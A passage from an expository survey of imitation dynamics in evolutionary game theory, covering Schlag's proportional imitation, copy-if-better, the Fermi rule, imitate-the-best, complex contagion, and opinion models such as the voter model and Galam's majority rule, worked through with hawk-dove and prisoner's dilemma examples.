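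If W is above 0.25, exploration keeps the population near an even split. If W is 0.09, the even split is unstable and there are two stable states, with 90% of people keeping right or 90% keeping left.

If many small towns all start with 52% of people keeping right, the equation predicts that every one will reach 90%. But chance tips some towns to the left early on, and over a very long time each town will sometimes switch sides, so both sides become equally likely. The average across towns then returns to 50%, though hardly any town has that share at a given moment. Helbing concludes that in such cases the replicator equation describes the most probable path of a single large population, and no longer the average over many.

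Some randomness can remain even in a large population. Bad weather, for example, can hit all the growers of one crop at once, so their losses don't average out. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2016), in *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks*, studied large populations that copy success while payoffs fluctuate. They found that the dynamics differ from earlier random versions of the replicator equation. But strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviated would earn less, are stable however large the shocks are.

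### Why anyone would copy this way

Helbing, as well as Björnerstedt and Weibull, found rules that produce the replicator equation, but did not show that people had good reason to use them. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; published as a journal article in 1998), Schlag instead looked for the best rule for a person with very little information.

His setting is a multi-armed bandit, a fixed list of actions that each have their own distribution of payoffs. People don't know these distributions, only the lowest and highest possible payoffs. In each round, everyone picks an action, earns a payoff and sees the action and payoff of one other person. They remember nothing from earlier rounds, so a rule must base the next choice on only these two actions and their payoffs.

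Schlag calls a rule improving if the switches it leads to never lower expected payoff, averaged over the population, for any set of payoff distributions within the known range and any starting mix of actions. He gives two reasons for wanting such a rule. A newcomer who takes over the place and action of a random member will not lose on average by using the rule, whatever the environment. And if everyone uses it, the population's average payoff is never expected to fall. He proves that these two conditions are equivalent.

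The first consequence is that people should only imitate, never switching to an action they haven't just seen. This holds even if you and the person you observe used the same action and both got the lowest possible payoff. You may both have been unlucky with a good action, and every other action may always give the minimum payoff. Switching would then lower your expected payoff, and an improving rule has to work in that environment too.

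### Why the response has to be proportional

An example illustrates the second consequence. Suppose payoffs can range from 0 to 10. Action A always pays 4, while action B pays 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise. B is therefore better on average if q is above 0.4 and worse if q is below 0.4. An improving rule must not cause net movement towards A when q is above 0.4, or towards B when q is below 0.4. When q is exactly 0.4, net movement must be zero.

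Let G be the net pull towards B when B has just paid 10. That is the probability that an A user who sees the B user switches, minus the probability that the B user switches on seeing the A user. Let L be the net pull towards A when B has just paid nothing. For the two to balance at q = 0.4,

0.4 × G = 0.6 × L,

so G is 1.5 times L. The payoff gaps in the two situations are 6 and 4, and 6 is also 1.5 times 4. The pull per point of payoff is therefore the same for the large gap and the small one. The numbers 4, 0 and 10 were arbitrary, and repeating the argument with others shows that the net pull must be proportional to the gap everywhere.

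Copy-if-better fails because it makes both pulls equal to 1. If q is 0.45, B is worth 4.5 on average, but people drift towards A.

Schlag's theorem says that a rule is improving if and only if it is imitative and, for any two people who use different actions,

(probability that the first copies the second) − (probability that the second copies the first) = σ × (second person's payoff − first person's payoff).

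The constant σ can differ from one pair of actions to another, but it must be between 0 and 1/R, inclusive, where R is again the distance from the lowest to the highest possible payoff. Many rules qualify because the theorem restricts only the difference between the two probabilities. Never switching and always taking the action one has just seen both qualify with σ = 0, and the rule based on dissatisfaction qualifies with σ = 1/R.

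To choose among them, Schlag compares how much they improve payoffs. With two actions, the expected rise in the average payoff per round is

x(1 − x) × σ × (difference in mean payoffs)².

A larger σ is better in every environment, and the best rules all have σ = 1/R. Of these, proportional imitation is the only one under which nobody copies a person who earns less. It also involves the least switching and gives the least variable average payoff in the next round. In the hawk-dove game, payoffs run from −2 to 2, so R is 4 and Schlag's version runs at a quarter of the replicator rate. Fontanari's faster version uses the largest gap between a hawk and a dove, which people could work out only if they knew the payoff table.

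Even the best rule can be slow. Suppose half the population uses the sure action worth 4 and half uses the gamble worth 4.5. The gamble's share rises by 1.25 percentage points in the first round and takes about 44 rounds to reach 90%. Schlag proves that a large enough population stays close to the discrete-time replicator equation over any fixed number of rounds. In an infinite population, everybody eventually uses the best action present at the start.

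### Observing two people

People often know how more than one acquaintance got on. Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, extends the analysis to two observed people. One could pick one of them at random and apply the old rule, but that wastes information. Scale payoffs so that they run from 0 to 1, and suppose the observer earned x and the two others earned y and z. The rule that Schlag recommends is to copy the person who earned y, if y is above x, with probability

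½ × (2 − z) × (y − x),

and likewise for the other person with y and z exchanged. If the observer earned 0.2 and the others 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.14. Picking one person at random and applying the old rule would give 0.2 and 0.1.

Under the new rule, someone who did badly is never worth copying, but their poor result makes the observer more likely to copy the other person. If the second person earned 0, the observer copies the first with probability 0.4, the same as if there were no second person. If the second person earned 1, the probability falls to 0.2.

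When everyone uses the rule, each strategy grows at its replicator rate multiplied by a factor equal to 2 minus the population's average payoff. This factor is the same for all strategies, so the shares move in the same direction as before, only faster. They move almost twice as fast when the average payoff is near the bottom of the range, and at almost the original speed when it is near the top.

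The case for this rule is weaker than the case for proportional imitation with one observation, because no rule is best in every environment once people see two others. Schlag shows this by constructing a rule that replaces the factor 2 − z with 2 when z is at most one half and with 0 otherwise. That rule is also improving, and it does better than the one he recommends when payoffs are generally low. His recommended rule does best among the rules that never do worse than the one-person rule. Imitate-the-best isn't improving, for much the same reason as copy-if-better.

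### Selection among copying rules

Few people would arrive at proportional imitation by proving theorems, so Björnerstedt and Schlag (1996), in *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior*, asked whether selection could lead people to it instead. In their model, people face a bandit with two actions and use competing rules to choose between them. Rules whose users earn more become more common, according to the replicator equation.

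Schlag explains the idea in an appendix to the bandit paper. If nearly everyone uses a rule that isn't improving, there is some environment in which they drift towards the worse action. In that environment, a few stubborn people who always choose the better action will earn more and increase in number. If nearly everyone instead uses a strictly improving rule, one with σ above zero, they find the better action before the stubborn minority has grown much. Both groups then earn the same, and the minority stops gaining.

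Björnerstedt and Schlag accordingly find that strictly improving rules are neutrally stable in every two-action bandit, which means that a small group using a different rule can't displace them. The rule based on dissatisfaction is also strictly improving, so this result doesn't single out proportional imitation. The result also assumes that selection among rules is slow compared with the copying of actions. If the stubborn minority could multiply before the others had found the better action, it might take over.

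### Limits of Schlag's argument

Everyone in the model faces the same decision problem. Real people often face different ones, and then copying success can do harm. Suppose crop A yields 8 on wet land and 2 on dry land, while crop B yields 6 on wet land and 4 on dry. Half the farmers have each kind of land, and all of them currently grow the right crop. Half the time, a dry-land farmer observes a wet-land farmer, who earned 4 points more. Because yields can range from 0 to 10, the dry-land farmer then switches with probability 0.4. After one round, a fifth of the dry-land farmers have switched to crop A and halved their yield, and the average over all farmers has dropped from 6 to 5.8. To avoid this, farmers would have to know whose land resembles theirs.

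Observation also has to be symmetric, with each person as likely to see another as to be seen by them. Suppose a safe action always pays 5 and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. People who see the gamble switch to it with probability 0.2, and gamblers who see the safe action switch with probability 0.3, so the safe action, which pays more on average, spreads. But if gamblers are twice as visible as everybody else, the relative rates of switching become 0.4 towards the gamble and 0.3 away from it, so the gamble spreads instead.

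A known range of payoffs matters because, if payoffs had no limit, an improving rule could at best leave the average payoff unchanged. Even with a limit, the possibility of one rare, very large payoff slows copying down. If payoffs can range from zero to a million, somebody who sees a neighbour earn 100 more should copy the neighbour with a probability of one in ten thousand. Hardly anyone would behave like that, and a person with some idea of which payoffs are likely would have no reason to.

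The guarantee holds on average over positions in the population, not for each individual. A person who already uses the best action can only lose by switching, but will sometimes switch after a run of bad luck. Schlag (1994), an earlier version of the argument, handles this by assuming that people think themselves equally likely to be in anyone's position. That assumption is reasonable for a newcomer, but much less so for someone who has been in the same job for twenty years and remembers their own results.

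In games the guarantee is even weaker, because payoffs change as people switch. Schlag extends the theorem to two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, who copy within their own group. Proportional imitation then moves each group towards better replies to the other group's current behaviour, assuming that behaviour stays the same. In the hawk-dove game everybody belongs to the same population, so doves that switch to hawk can raise their expected payoff against the current mix while the spread of hawks lowers the average payoff.

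The argument also depends on people knowing little. Schlag shows that if they could see the mean payoffs of their own action and of the one they observe, the best rule would be copy-if-better, because there would be no luck to discount. If they knew everything about the current situation, they should choose the best reply to it. Helbing cites Schlag's theorem as proof that his own rule is the best one for learning. Schlag's point about information weakens that claim, because the people in Helbing's model compare mean payoffs and so have no reason to hesitate over a small gap.

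## Copying rules that give other dynamics

Proportional imitation requires people to copy with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Someone who only hears that a neighbour had a better year can't do that, and many people who do know the gap would probably copy whatever its size. Where a population settles can depend on how people respond to a gap, whom they look at and how many examples they need before they copy.

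### Copy-if-better

The least demanding rule is copy-if-better. A person observes one other person and copies them if that person's realized payoff was higher, by however little. In *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, the economist George Loginov points out that people who follow it don't need to know the game, the list of available strategies or the population state. They need to know only which of two results was better. The rule leads to

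dx_i/dt = x_i × (sum over j of x_j × [P(i beats j) − P(j beats i)]),

where P(i beats j) is the probability that a random user of i earned more than a random user of j, each against their own opponent.

In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 6, a hawk that met a dove earned 2, which is more than any dove earns. A hawk that met another hawk earned −2, which is less than any dove earns. If x is the share of hawks, a hawk therefore beats a dove with probability 1 − x and loses to it with probability x, so

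dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The hawk share now settles at 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because hawks earn 0 on average there while doves earn 0.5. Between those two shares, hawks spread even though they earn less on average than doves. When hawks are 40% of the population, they average 0.4 and doves average 0.6, but 60% of the hawks have just taken a whole prize and look worth copying.

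The rest point stays at 1/2 for any loss from injury that exceeds the value of the prize. If that loss rises from 6 to 100, the Nash equilibrium falls to 2% hawks. Under copy-if-better, the hawks' average payoff falls to −23.5, but they still make up half the population because a result of −49 ranks below a dove's result, just as −2 did.

The outcome also depends on whether people compare average payoffs or the results of individual fights. The −2 is an average over the two hawks in a fight. If the winner gets 2 and the loser gets −6, half of the hawks that fought also look worth copying. The last factor in the equation then changes from 1 − 2x to 1 − x, and hawks take over completely. Under proportional imitation, splitting the average in this way changes only how fast the strategies spread.

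Copy-if-better gives the same result as the replicator equation, apart from speed, when the game has only two possible payoffs, such as winning and losing, because unequal payoffs can then differ by only one amount. In other two-strategy games it keeps the number of rest points and their stability but can shift their positions. Suppose A users get 10 when they meet another A user and nothing otherwise, while B users always get 3. A does better on average when more than 30% of people use it, but under copy-if-better it spreads only when more than 50% do.

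### The Fermi rule

Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function of the same shape in physics, a person copies the observed person with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × gap)),

where the gap is the observed person's payoff minus the observer's own, and s measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. The probability is one half when both earn the same, and it approaches 1 or 0 for large gaps in either direction. Unlike proportional imitation, the rule works without a known limit on payoffs. Its cost is that people sometimes copy others who earn less.

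Suppose people compare mean payoffs, and let d be the mean payoff of A minus that of B. A user of B who sees A switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sd)), and a user of A who sees B switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(sd)). The difference between these is tanh(sd/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. Since both kinds of meeting are equally common,

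dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(sd/2).

The right-hand side has the same sign as in the replicator equation, so the hawk share still settles at 1/3. With s = 1 and 20% hawks, doves that see a hawk switch 60% of the time and hawks that see a dove switch 40% of the time, so the hawk share rises at 0.032 per unit of time. For small s, tanh is nearly linear, so the equation is almost exactly the replicator equation at s/2 times its speed.

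If people compare realized payoffs instead, the rest point moves. The net pull towards hawk is then the average of tanh over the four possible pairs of results, which differs from tanh of the average gap. Because tanh flattens out, a gap of 3 counts for less than three times as much as a gap of 1, which discounts the hawks' heavy losses. The rest point is 33.5% hawks when s is 0.1, 41% when s is 1 and 49% when s is 3. As s grows without limit, the rule becomes copy-if-better and the share of hawks approaches 50%.

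Under the Fermi rule, people keep copying each other even at equilibrium, so a finite population fluctuates at random until one type eventually takes over completely, which is called fixation. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018), in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*, studied how long this takes for S-shaped rules of this kind. They assumed a potential game, in which a single function of the population state rises whenever someone switches to a strategy with a higher payoff. They found that the population stays near a stable mixture for a time that grows exponentially with population size, so fixation may not matter in practice for a large group.

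Chance matters sooner at a Nash equilibrium that is stable from only one side. In an example by Zino and colleagues, an action earns more than its alternative whenever fewer than 75% of people use it, except at exactly 25%, where the two earn the same. According to the average equation, if the share using the action starts below 25%, it rises to 25% and stops. In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 people, the share stayed near 25% fairly briefly, then drifted past it and climbed to 75%, where it remained.

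### Imitate-the-best

Imitate-the-best means copying whoever earned most among the people observed. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) analyses a version in which everyone can see the highest earner in the whole population. People belong to types that get different payoffs from the same choice. At each step, one random person switches to the current top earner's strategy, even if the two belong to different types. In small populations the switching can go on forever, because each switch can change which strategy the top earner uses.

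For a large population, let x be the share who use A. As long as both strategies have users of every type,

- dx/dt = 1 − x when the best-paid A user earns more than the best-paid B user,
- dx/dt = −x when the best-paid B user earns more.

When the two are equal, the rate can take any value between −x and 1 − x. The rate jumps at that point, so the usual theory for smooth equations doesn't apply. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that this system always converges, and that the swings in the shares vanish as the population grows. They simulated one mixture of six types 100 times at each of four population sizes, from 40 to 320 people, and the swings were smaller in larger populations.

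Here a population can converge while some people still use the strategy that earns them less. The six-type example has a stable state in which about 51% of each type uses A. In that state, the highest-earning A user and the highest-earning B user earn the same, but they belong to different types. People of one type, a fifth of the population, would each earn 1.49 from A and 0.69 from B, yet nearly half of them use B because they copy a top earner whose circumstances differ from theirs.

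With only one type and mean payoffs, the hawk share moves straight to 1/3. Realized payoffs lead to a much worse outcome. If each person compares their own latest payoff with those of nine others and copies the best, the population settles at about 82% hawks, with an average payoff of −1. This happens because hawk looks best whenever the ten people include a hawk that has just met a dove, and they usually do. A bigger sample gives people more information but leaves them worse off, because it mainly raises the chance of including one of these lucky hawks.

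### When one example isn't enough

People may ignore a new behaviour until they have seen it several times, for example because they doubt that it is legitimate or credible. Researchers call this complex contagion. *Social learning with complex contagion* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2024) combines it with the Fermi rule. A person meets a sample of others and considers switching only if the share x who use the other strategy reaches a threshold. Thresholds vary at random so that the person considers switching with probability x^γ.

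With γ = 1 this is ordinary copying. With γ = 2 the probability is x², the same as the chance that two random contacts both use the other strategy. When 10% use it, a person considers it only 1% of the time. With γ = 1/2 that figure is 32%, so people give a rare strategy more attention than its numbers warrant. In large populations with a small s, the result is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) [x^(γ−1) (1 + αD) − (1 − x)^(γ−1) (1 − αD)],

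where D is the mean payoff gap in favour of the strategy with share x, and α is s/2. Setting γ to 1 leaves 2αD in the square brackets, which is the replicator equation with a different speed.

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. Defectors earn c more than cooperators in every state, so D is −c and the size of b has no effect. Under ordinary copying, cooperation dies out. If γ is above 1, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both stable outcomes, with a tipping point between them. If γ is below 1, there is a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With c = 2 and α = 0.15, the tipping point for γ = 2 is at 65% cooperators, and the mixture for γ = 1/2 contains 22% cooperators.

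A need for several exposures (γ above 1) therefore protects cooperation only where most people already cooperate, and doesn't help it get started. The lasting mixture comes from the opposite tendency, favouring rare behaviour.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also find that defection wins for every γ when αc is above 1. This looks like an artefact of the approximation, because 1 − αc represents a chance of copying and is then negative. Under the original S-shaped rule, the chance stays positive, and for γ = 1/2 the ratio of cooperators to defectors settles at e^(−2sc), which can be tiny but is never zero.

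In the hawk-dove game, requiring more exposures can make everyone better off. With γ = 2, s = 1 and the full S-shaped rule, the equilibrium at 1/3 hawks disappears and a tipping point appears at about 80% hawks. If the population starts below that point, it ends up all doves, and everyone earns 1 instead of 2/3. A lone hawk would earn 2, but hardly anyone would consider copying it.

### Communities that rarely meet

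So far anyone could copy anyone. Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, keep payoffs dependent on the whole population but let people learn mostly within their own community. Users of strategy i in community h switch to j at the rate

f_ij × (sum over k of W_hk x_jk),

where W_hk is how often people in h observe people in k, and x_jk is the share of the total population that lives in k and uses j. The copying rate f_ij can follow almost any rule based on mean payoffs. It only has to be higher towards the better-paying strategy than away from it.

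Como and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a population with limited contact still converges to the set of Nash equilibria from any start where each strategy has some users. Observation has to go equally in both directions, some chain of contacts must link all the communities, and the game has to be a potential game whose Nash equilibria all involve every strategy. The hawk-dove game is one such game, so its total hawk share still goes to 1/3.

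The rules differ in what happens inside each community. Under the Fermi rule, people keep copying when payoffs are equal, which mixes the communities until each has the same hawk share. Under proportional imitation based on mean payoffs, copying stops once everyone earns the same, so two villages of equal size could stay at 50% and 17% hawks forever. The difference would persist only because nobody has a reason to change, though an outsider might think it was a cultural difference with some other cause.

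One-way contact between communities can preserve a worse strategy. In one of the paper's examples, strategy A always has a payoff of 1 and strategy B a payoff of 0. A large community with 70% of the population uses only B and never observes the other community. The remaining 30% observe both communities, and people copy A at twice the rate they copy B. When the rate of outside contact is a fifth of the rate of inside contact, about 47% of the small community ends up using B, because its members keep copying it from the large community.

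If the game isn't a potential game, a population may not settle even with two-way contact. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, communities using an S-shaped rule cycled.

### Payoff shocks

Mertikopoulos and Viossat model shocks that hit every user of a strategy at once by adding them to the replicator equation. For two strategies, if A earns m more than B on average, A's share X follows

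dX = X(1 − X) [m dt + σ dW],

where dW is a random step with mean zero and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two strategies' shocks.

If m is zero, one strategy still takes over in the end, and each wins with a probability equal to its starting share. This happens because equal good and bad luck reduces the share of whichever strategy is rare. For example, if a strategy has 1% of users, a good year that raises its share by a fifth brings it to 1.2%, and a bad year that then cuts it by a fifth brings it to 0.96%. The reverse order gives the same result.

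A better average payoff has to overcome this effect. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that the worse strategy is certain to die out if m exceeds σ²/2. Below that limit, the worse strategy can win. Suppose A earns 1 more than B on average (m = 1) and each strategy's shocks have a variance of 2, so σ²/2 is 2. Starting from an even split, A has about an 82% chance of taking over, and B has about an 18% chance.

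Payoff shocks affect copying and breeding differently. In breeding, shocks reduce a type's long-run growth, so a type with the best average payoff but much larger shocks is certain to disappear. When people copy, noise makes the outcome less predictable but doesn't put the noisier strategy at a disadvantage. If people instead compare payoffs accumulated since the start, the shocks average out and the worse strategy dies out at any noise level.

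### What survives across the rules

The rest point is quite sensitive to the rule. For the hawk-dove game, with −2 as the result of a fight for each hawk, the outcomes are:

| Rule | Hawk share at rest | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional imitation | 33% | 0.67 |
| Fermi rule, mean payoffs | 33% | 0.67 |
| Fermi rule, realized payoffs, s = 1 | 41% | 0.50 |
| Copy-if-better, realized payoffs | 50% | 0.25 |
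| Imitate-the-best of ten realized payoffs | 82% | −1.01 |

The last three rules would all settle at 33% if people could compare mean payoffs.

Some copying rules eliminate strictly dominated strategies even though they don't follow the replicator equation. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more in every population state. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of its users to users of the better strategy shrinks at a rate equal to the payoff gap. Loginov proves that copy-if-better also eliminates such strategies, even though it doesn't always favor the strategy with the higher average payoff. Against any given opponent, the better strategy earns more, so its users win more of their comparisons with everybody else.

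The result is weaker for a strategy that loses only to a mixture of others. Suppose one strategy always has a payoff of 2, while two others have payoffs of 4 or 1, with one getting 4 whenever the other gets 1. An equal mixture of those two always averages 2.5. The replicator equation eliminates the first strategy, but it can survive under copy-if-better, because in some population states each of the other two does better than it only half the time.

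Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, argue that even the basic result depends on the standard models' assumption that the chance of considering a strategy exactly equals its share. Suppose instead that people who meet someone with their own strategy, and so learn little, try once more. A user of strategy i then considers a different strategy j with probability x_j(1 + x_i), where x_i and x_j are the two strategies' shares. Users of a common strategy often have to try twice, so they consider each alternative more often than they would if the chance equaled its share.

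Suppose strategy A always has a payoff of 10 and strategy B a payoff of 8. Each person gets two tries at finding someone who uses the other strategy and, if successful, adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff, here 100% for A and 80% for B. When 10% of people use B, an A user finds a B user with probability 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, and a B user finds an A user with probability 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. About 13.7% of the population therefore switches to B per round of revisions, while 9.9% switches to A. B spreads until a third of the population uses it, and its share stays there. With two tries, B survives as long as its payoff is more than half of A's, and more tries make it more common.

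These people never compare B with what they already have. If they switched only to better payoffs, nobody would leave A, and B would die out. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore also prove that a dominated strategy can survive when people do compare payoffs, if the population keeps cycling and the rule favours rare or common strategies.

In the simplest case, an outside condition alternates between two states. One strategy has a payoff of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, another has the reverse, and a third is a copy of the second strategy with a payoff that is always slightly lower. When conditions turn against the second and third strategies, users of the more common one look around more and abandon it faster, which offsets the inferior copy's handicap. In simulations with up to four tries, the inferior copy kept an average share of about 20% when its handicap was 0.05, and about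 10% when it was 0.1.

Copying rules that favour common strategies can allow dominated strategies to survive. In some games, if people meet several others and consider only the most common strategy among them, almost the whole population keeps playing a dominated strategy. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dominated strategy, so its survival under complex contagion is another example. Standard imitation eliminates dominated strategies in every game only because two strategies with equal payoffs grow at exactly the same rate. A small bias in whom people notice is enough to make those rates differ.

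As with the replicator equation, a strategy that nobody uses stays absent under every rule here. Better information about payoffs, a larger sample or more contact between communities can't introduce it, because there is no user to observe. In a finite population, the set of strategies can shrink but not grow, since a strategy sometimes loses its last user by chance.

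## Yes-or-no opinions spread by copying

Many opinions have no payoff to compare, unlike the harvests of neighbouring farmers. A person who supports a new law rarely earns more than one who opposes it, yet people still pick up such views from each other. The simplest opinion models therefore leave payoffs out. Later models add them to represent the comfort of being in the majority.

### The voter model

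In the voter model, everyone holds one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person adopts another person's opinion. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) describes these voters as having no self-confidence.

Let x be the share of a well-mixed population that holds opinion A, with the rest holding B. As in Fontanari's proof, B holders observe A holders as often as A holders observe B holders. Here no payoff difference makes one switch more likely than the other, so the expected value of x never changes.

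In a finite population, the actual share still changes at random until everyone holds the same opinion. Suppose 30 out of 100 people hold A. The expected share of A holders stays at 30%, but the actual share must end at either 0% or 100%, so A must take over with probability 0.3. An opinion's chance of fixation, or taking over the whole population, therefore equals its starting share. A new opinion held by just one of the 100 people has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to the other 99.

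People with more contacts get copied more often. According to *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), when people have different numbers of contacts, the expected share is no longer constant, but it stays constant if each person is weighted by their number of contacts. If one person is linked to nine others who have no other links, that person has half the total weight, so their opinion wins half the time when the other nine all start with the opposite one.

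Random copying takes a long time to produce agreement. In a well-mixed population of N people, the average time to fixation is approximately

−N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where one unit of time gives each person one chance to revise on average. Starting from an even split, 1,000 people need about 693 units and a million people need about 693,000. Agreement takes longer still if people copy only their nearest neighbours on a line, where the time grows with the square of N.

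### A few people who never change

Inflexible people, whom physicists often call zealots, never change their opinion, though others can copy it. A single inflexible holder of A guarantees that A eventually takes over a finite population, because B can lose its last holder and A can't.

If there are inflexible people on both sides, neither opinion can take over the whole population. Mobilia and colleagues show that the average share of each opinion settles at its share among the inflexible. If 20 inflexible people hold A and 10 hold B, then on average two-thirds of the population hold A, even if there are a million people.

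The size of the fluctuations depends on the number of inflexible people, not their share of the population. With one on each side, every split is equally likely. With 50 on each side, the share of A has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around one half, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

The paper compares these fluctuations with US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, leaving out years with strong third candidates. The winner's share in those elections ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. The resemblance is only qualitative and requires very few inflexible voters. With a million on each side, still a modest number of loyal partisans for the United States, the standard deviation of the vote share would be under 0.04 percentage points. Real swings probably come from events that affect many voters at once.

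### Galam's majority rule

People often discuss an issue in groups, where the larger side has an advantage. In *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry* (2002), the physicist Serge Galam modelled public debate as a series of such discussions in offices, homes and bars. In his model, people meet in small random groups, adopt their group's majority opinion, and then reshuffle into new groups.

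In groups of three, the opinion that starts with more than half the population always wins if the population is very large. Groups of four can tie. Galam assumed that a tied group is in doubt and therefore keeps the status quo, so a reform needs at least three of the four. If p is the share in favour, the share after one round is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

If support for the reform starts at 70%, it falls to 65%, 57%, 42%, 20% and 3% in successive rounds, and then to practically nothing. The reform needs more than 77% support at the start to survive. In Galam's main example, group sizes vary from one to six, the threshold is 74%, and support that starts at 70% disappears in eleven rounds. If half of the groups are pairs and half are threes, no reform can succeed unless everyone already supports it.

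The minority wins in this model because ties are common and always settled in its favour, even though it doesn't organise and nobody is more persuasive than anyone else. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) generalises the rule by letting unspoken prejudices settle a tie in favour of opinion A with probability k. In groups of four, an opinion that wins every tie can win overall from any starting share above 23%.

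Galam applied the model to the French referendum on the Maastricht treaty, where Yes was expected to win easily but won narrowly. He conjectured that two more weeks of debate would have produced a No. Nobody can check this, and support can shrink during a campaign for many other reasons. The basic rule also predicts unanimity, which referendums rarely come close to. Galam expected that in practice people who refuse to change their minds would prevent unanimity.

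Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, added inflexible people, who never change their opinion, to groups of three. If 10% of the population are inflexible A holders and nobody is inflexible about B, A needs a starting share of only about 43.5%, including the inflexible holders, to win. If inflexible A holders exceed roughly 17% of the population, A wins from any start. When both sides have equal numbers of inflexible people, the initial majority keeps its lead unless the inflexible share exceeds 25% per side, in which case the population moves to an even split.

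### Opinions that pay when others share them

Under Galam's rule, people switch directly to the majority view. Soares and Fontanari (2024), in *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics*, turned the same situation into a game. Each person joins a random group of N and earns a high payoff if their opinion is in the majority or a low one if it is in the minority. They then compare payoffs with a random peer, who played in their own group, and copy that peer's opinion if the peer earned more.

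Someone who holds opinion A does well or badly depending only on how many others in the group hold A. With only two possible payoffs, proportional imitation and copy-if-better are the same rule.

Set the payoffs to 1 and 0. The opinion shares in a large population then follow the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (mean payoff of A − mean payoff of B).

For groups of four with ties decided by a fair coin, an A holder wins if at least two of the three others hold A, and wins half the time if exactly one does. The mean payoff of A is therefore

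x³ + 3x²(1 − x) + ½ × 3x(1 − x)².

At x = 0.52, this is 0.141 + 0.389 + 0.180 = 0.710. The same calculation for B gives 0.111 + 0.359 + 0.195 = 0.665. The gap is 0.045, and multiplying it by x(1 − x) = 0.2496 gives 0.011, so A's share grows by 1.1 percentage points per unit of time.

Growth accelerates as the lead widens, and A reaches 90% after about 6.3 units. Under Galam's rule with fair ties, the share rises from 52% to 53% in the first round and reaches 90% after eight rounds. The two models therefore give similar results when ties are fair, and the initial majority wins in both.

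### How a bias in ties separates the two models

Suppose people meet in pairs and disagreements favour A with probability 0.6. In the game, an A holder earns 1 on meeting another A holder and 0.6 on average on meeting a B holder. A B holder earns 1 with a fellow B holder and 0.4 otherwise. The gap in mean payoffs is

[x + 0.6(1 − x)] − [(1 − x) + 0.4x] = x − 0.4,

so A spreads only if it starts above 40%. Under Galam's rule, a pair that agrees changes nothing and a pair that disagrees moves to A six times out of ten. A's share rises by 0.2x(1 − x) per round, so A wins from any starting share above zero. At 30%, A loses 2.1 percentage points per unit of time in the game and gains 4.2 per round under Galam's rule.

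The difference comes from the pairs that agree. In the game, two B holders who meet both earn the full payoff, and other people may then copy them. The more common opinion therefore gains an advantage from being common, and a moderate bias in ties can't offset that advantage when A is rare.

The game also makes reforms easier to pass. If every tie goes to the status quo, a reform needs these starting shares to win:

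| Group size | Galam's rule | Opinion game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | cannot win | cannot win |
| 4 | 77% | 65% |
| 6 | 65% | 59% |

In groups of four, a reform that starts with 70% support loses its support under Galam's rule but wins unanimous approval in the game. In both models, people give in to majorities, but which side wins depends on whether they yield to their current group or copy a successful person from another group. A prediction about a real referendum would need evidence of which of these people do.

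### Chance in finite populations

In the voter model, an opinion that starts at 52% has a 52% chance of fixation in a population of any size. In the game, the same small lead raises the chance of fixation more in a larger population. Soares and Fontanari simulated populations of 200 to 3,200 people, with 100,000 runs for each setting. With fair ties, A's chance of fixation depended on its lead multiplied by the square root of the population size. A starting share of 54% among 400 people therefore gives the same chance as 52% among 1,600.

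The square root appears because random fluctuations shrink at that rate as a population grows. If we treat the early phase as a random walk with a push towards the larger camp, a 52% start in groups of four gives A about an 82% chance of winning among 200 people and 98% among 1,000. Larger discussion groups also sharpen the threshold, but slowly. Going from groups of four to groups of 32 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the population by 3.5.

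Agreement comes far sooner than in the voter model. From an even split, the average time to fixation in groups of four closely fits

ln(1.40 M²),

where M is the population size. That is about 14 units for 1,000 people, against 693 in the voter model. If the formula holds beyond the sizes in the simulations, a million people need only 28. Time grows logarithmically because a lead that chance has created grows in proportion to itself. Away from the threshold, fixation is faster still, at about 7 units for 1,000 people when A starts at 25%.

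The replicator equation leaves out this part of the process. It predicts no change at exactly 50%. Even with 10,000 people, individual runs that started at 52% differed visibly from its curve. With 100,000 people, they followed it closely.

### Earlier games between pairs

Earlier games about opinions had people play in pairs. In *An evolutionary game theory model of binary opinion formation* (2010), Ding, Liu and colleagues gave most people a game that rewards agreement and gave contrarians one that rewards being in the minority. With suitable payoffs they recovered a standard majority model, and their results with contrarians agreed with Galam's.

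Yang (2016), in *A consensus opinion model based on the evolutionary game*, placed people on a network in which a few hubs have many contacts. Two connected people each gain b if they agree and each lose c if they disagree. Each person adds up these payoffs across all their contacts, compares the total with that of a random contact, and copies that contact's opinion with a probability given by the Fermi rule. In simulations of 5,000 people with b = 1, agreement came fastest when c was about 1.2.

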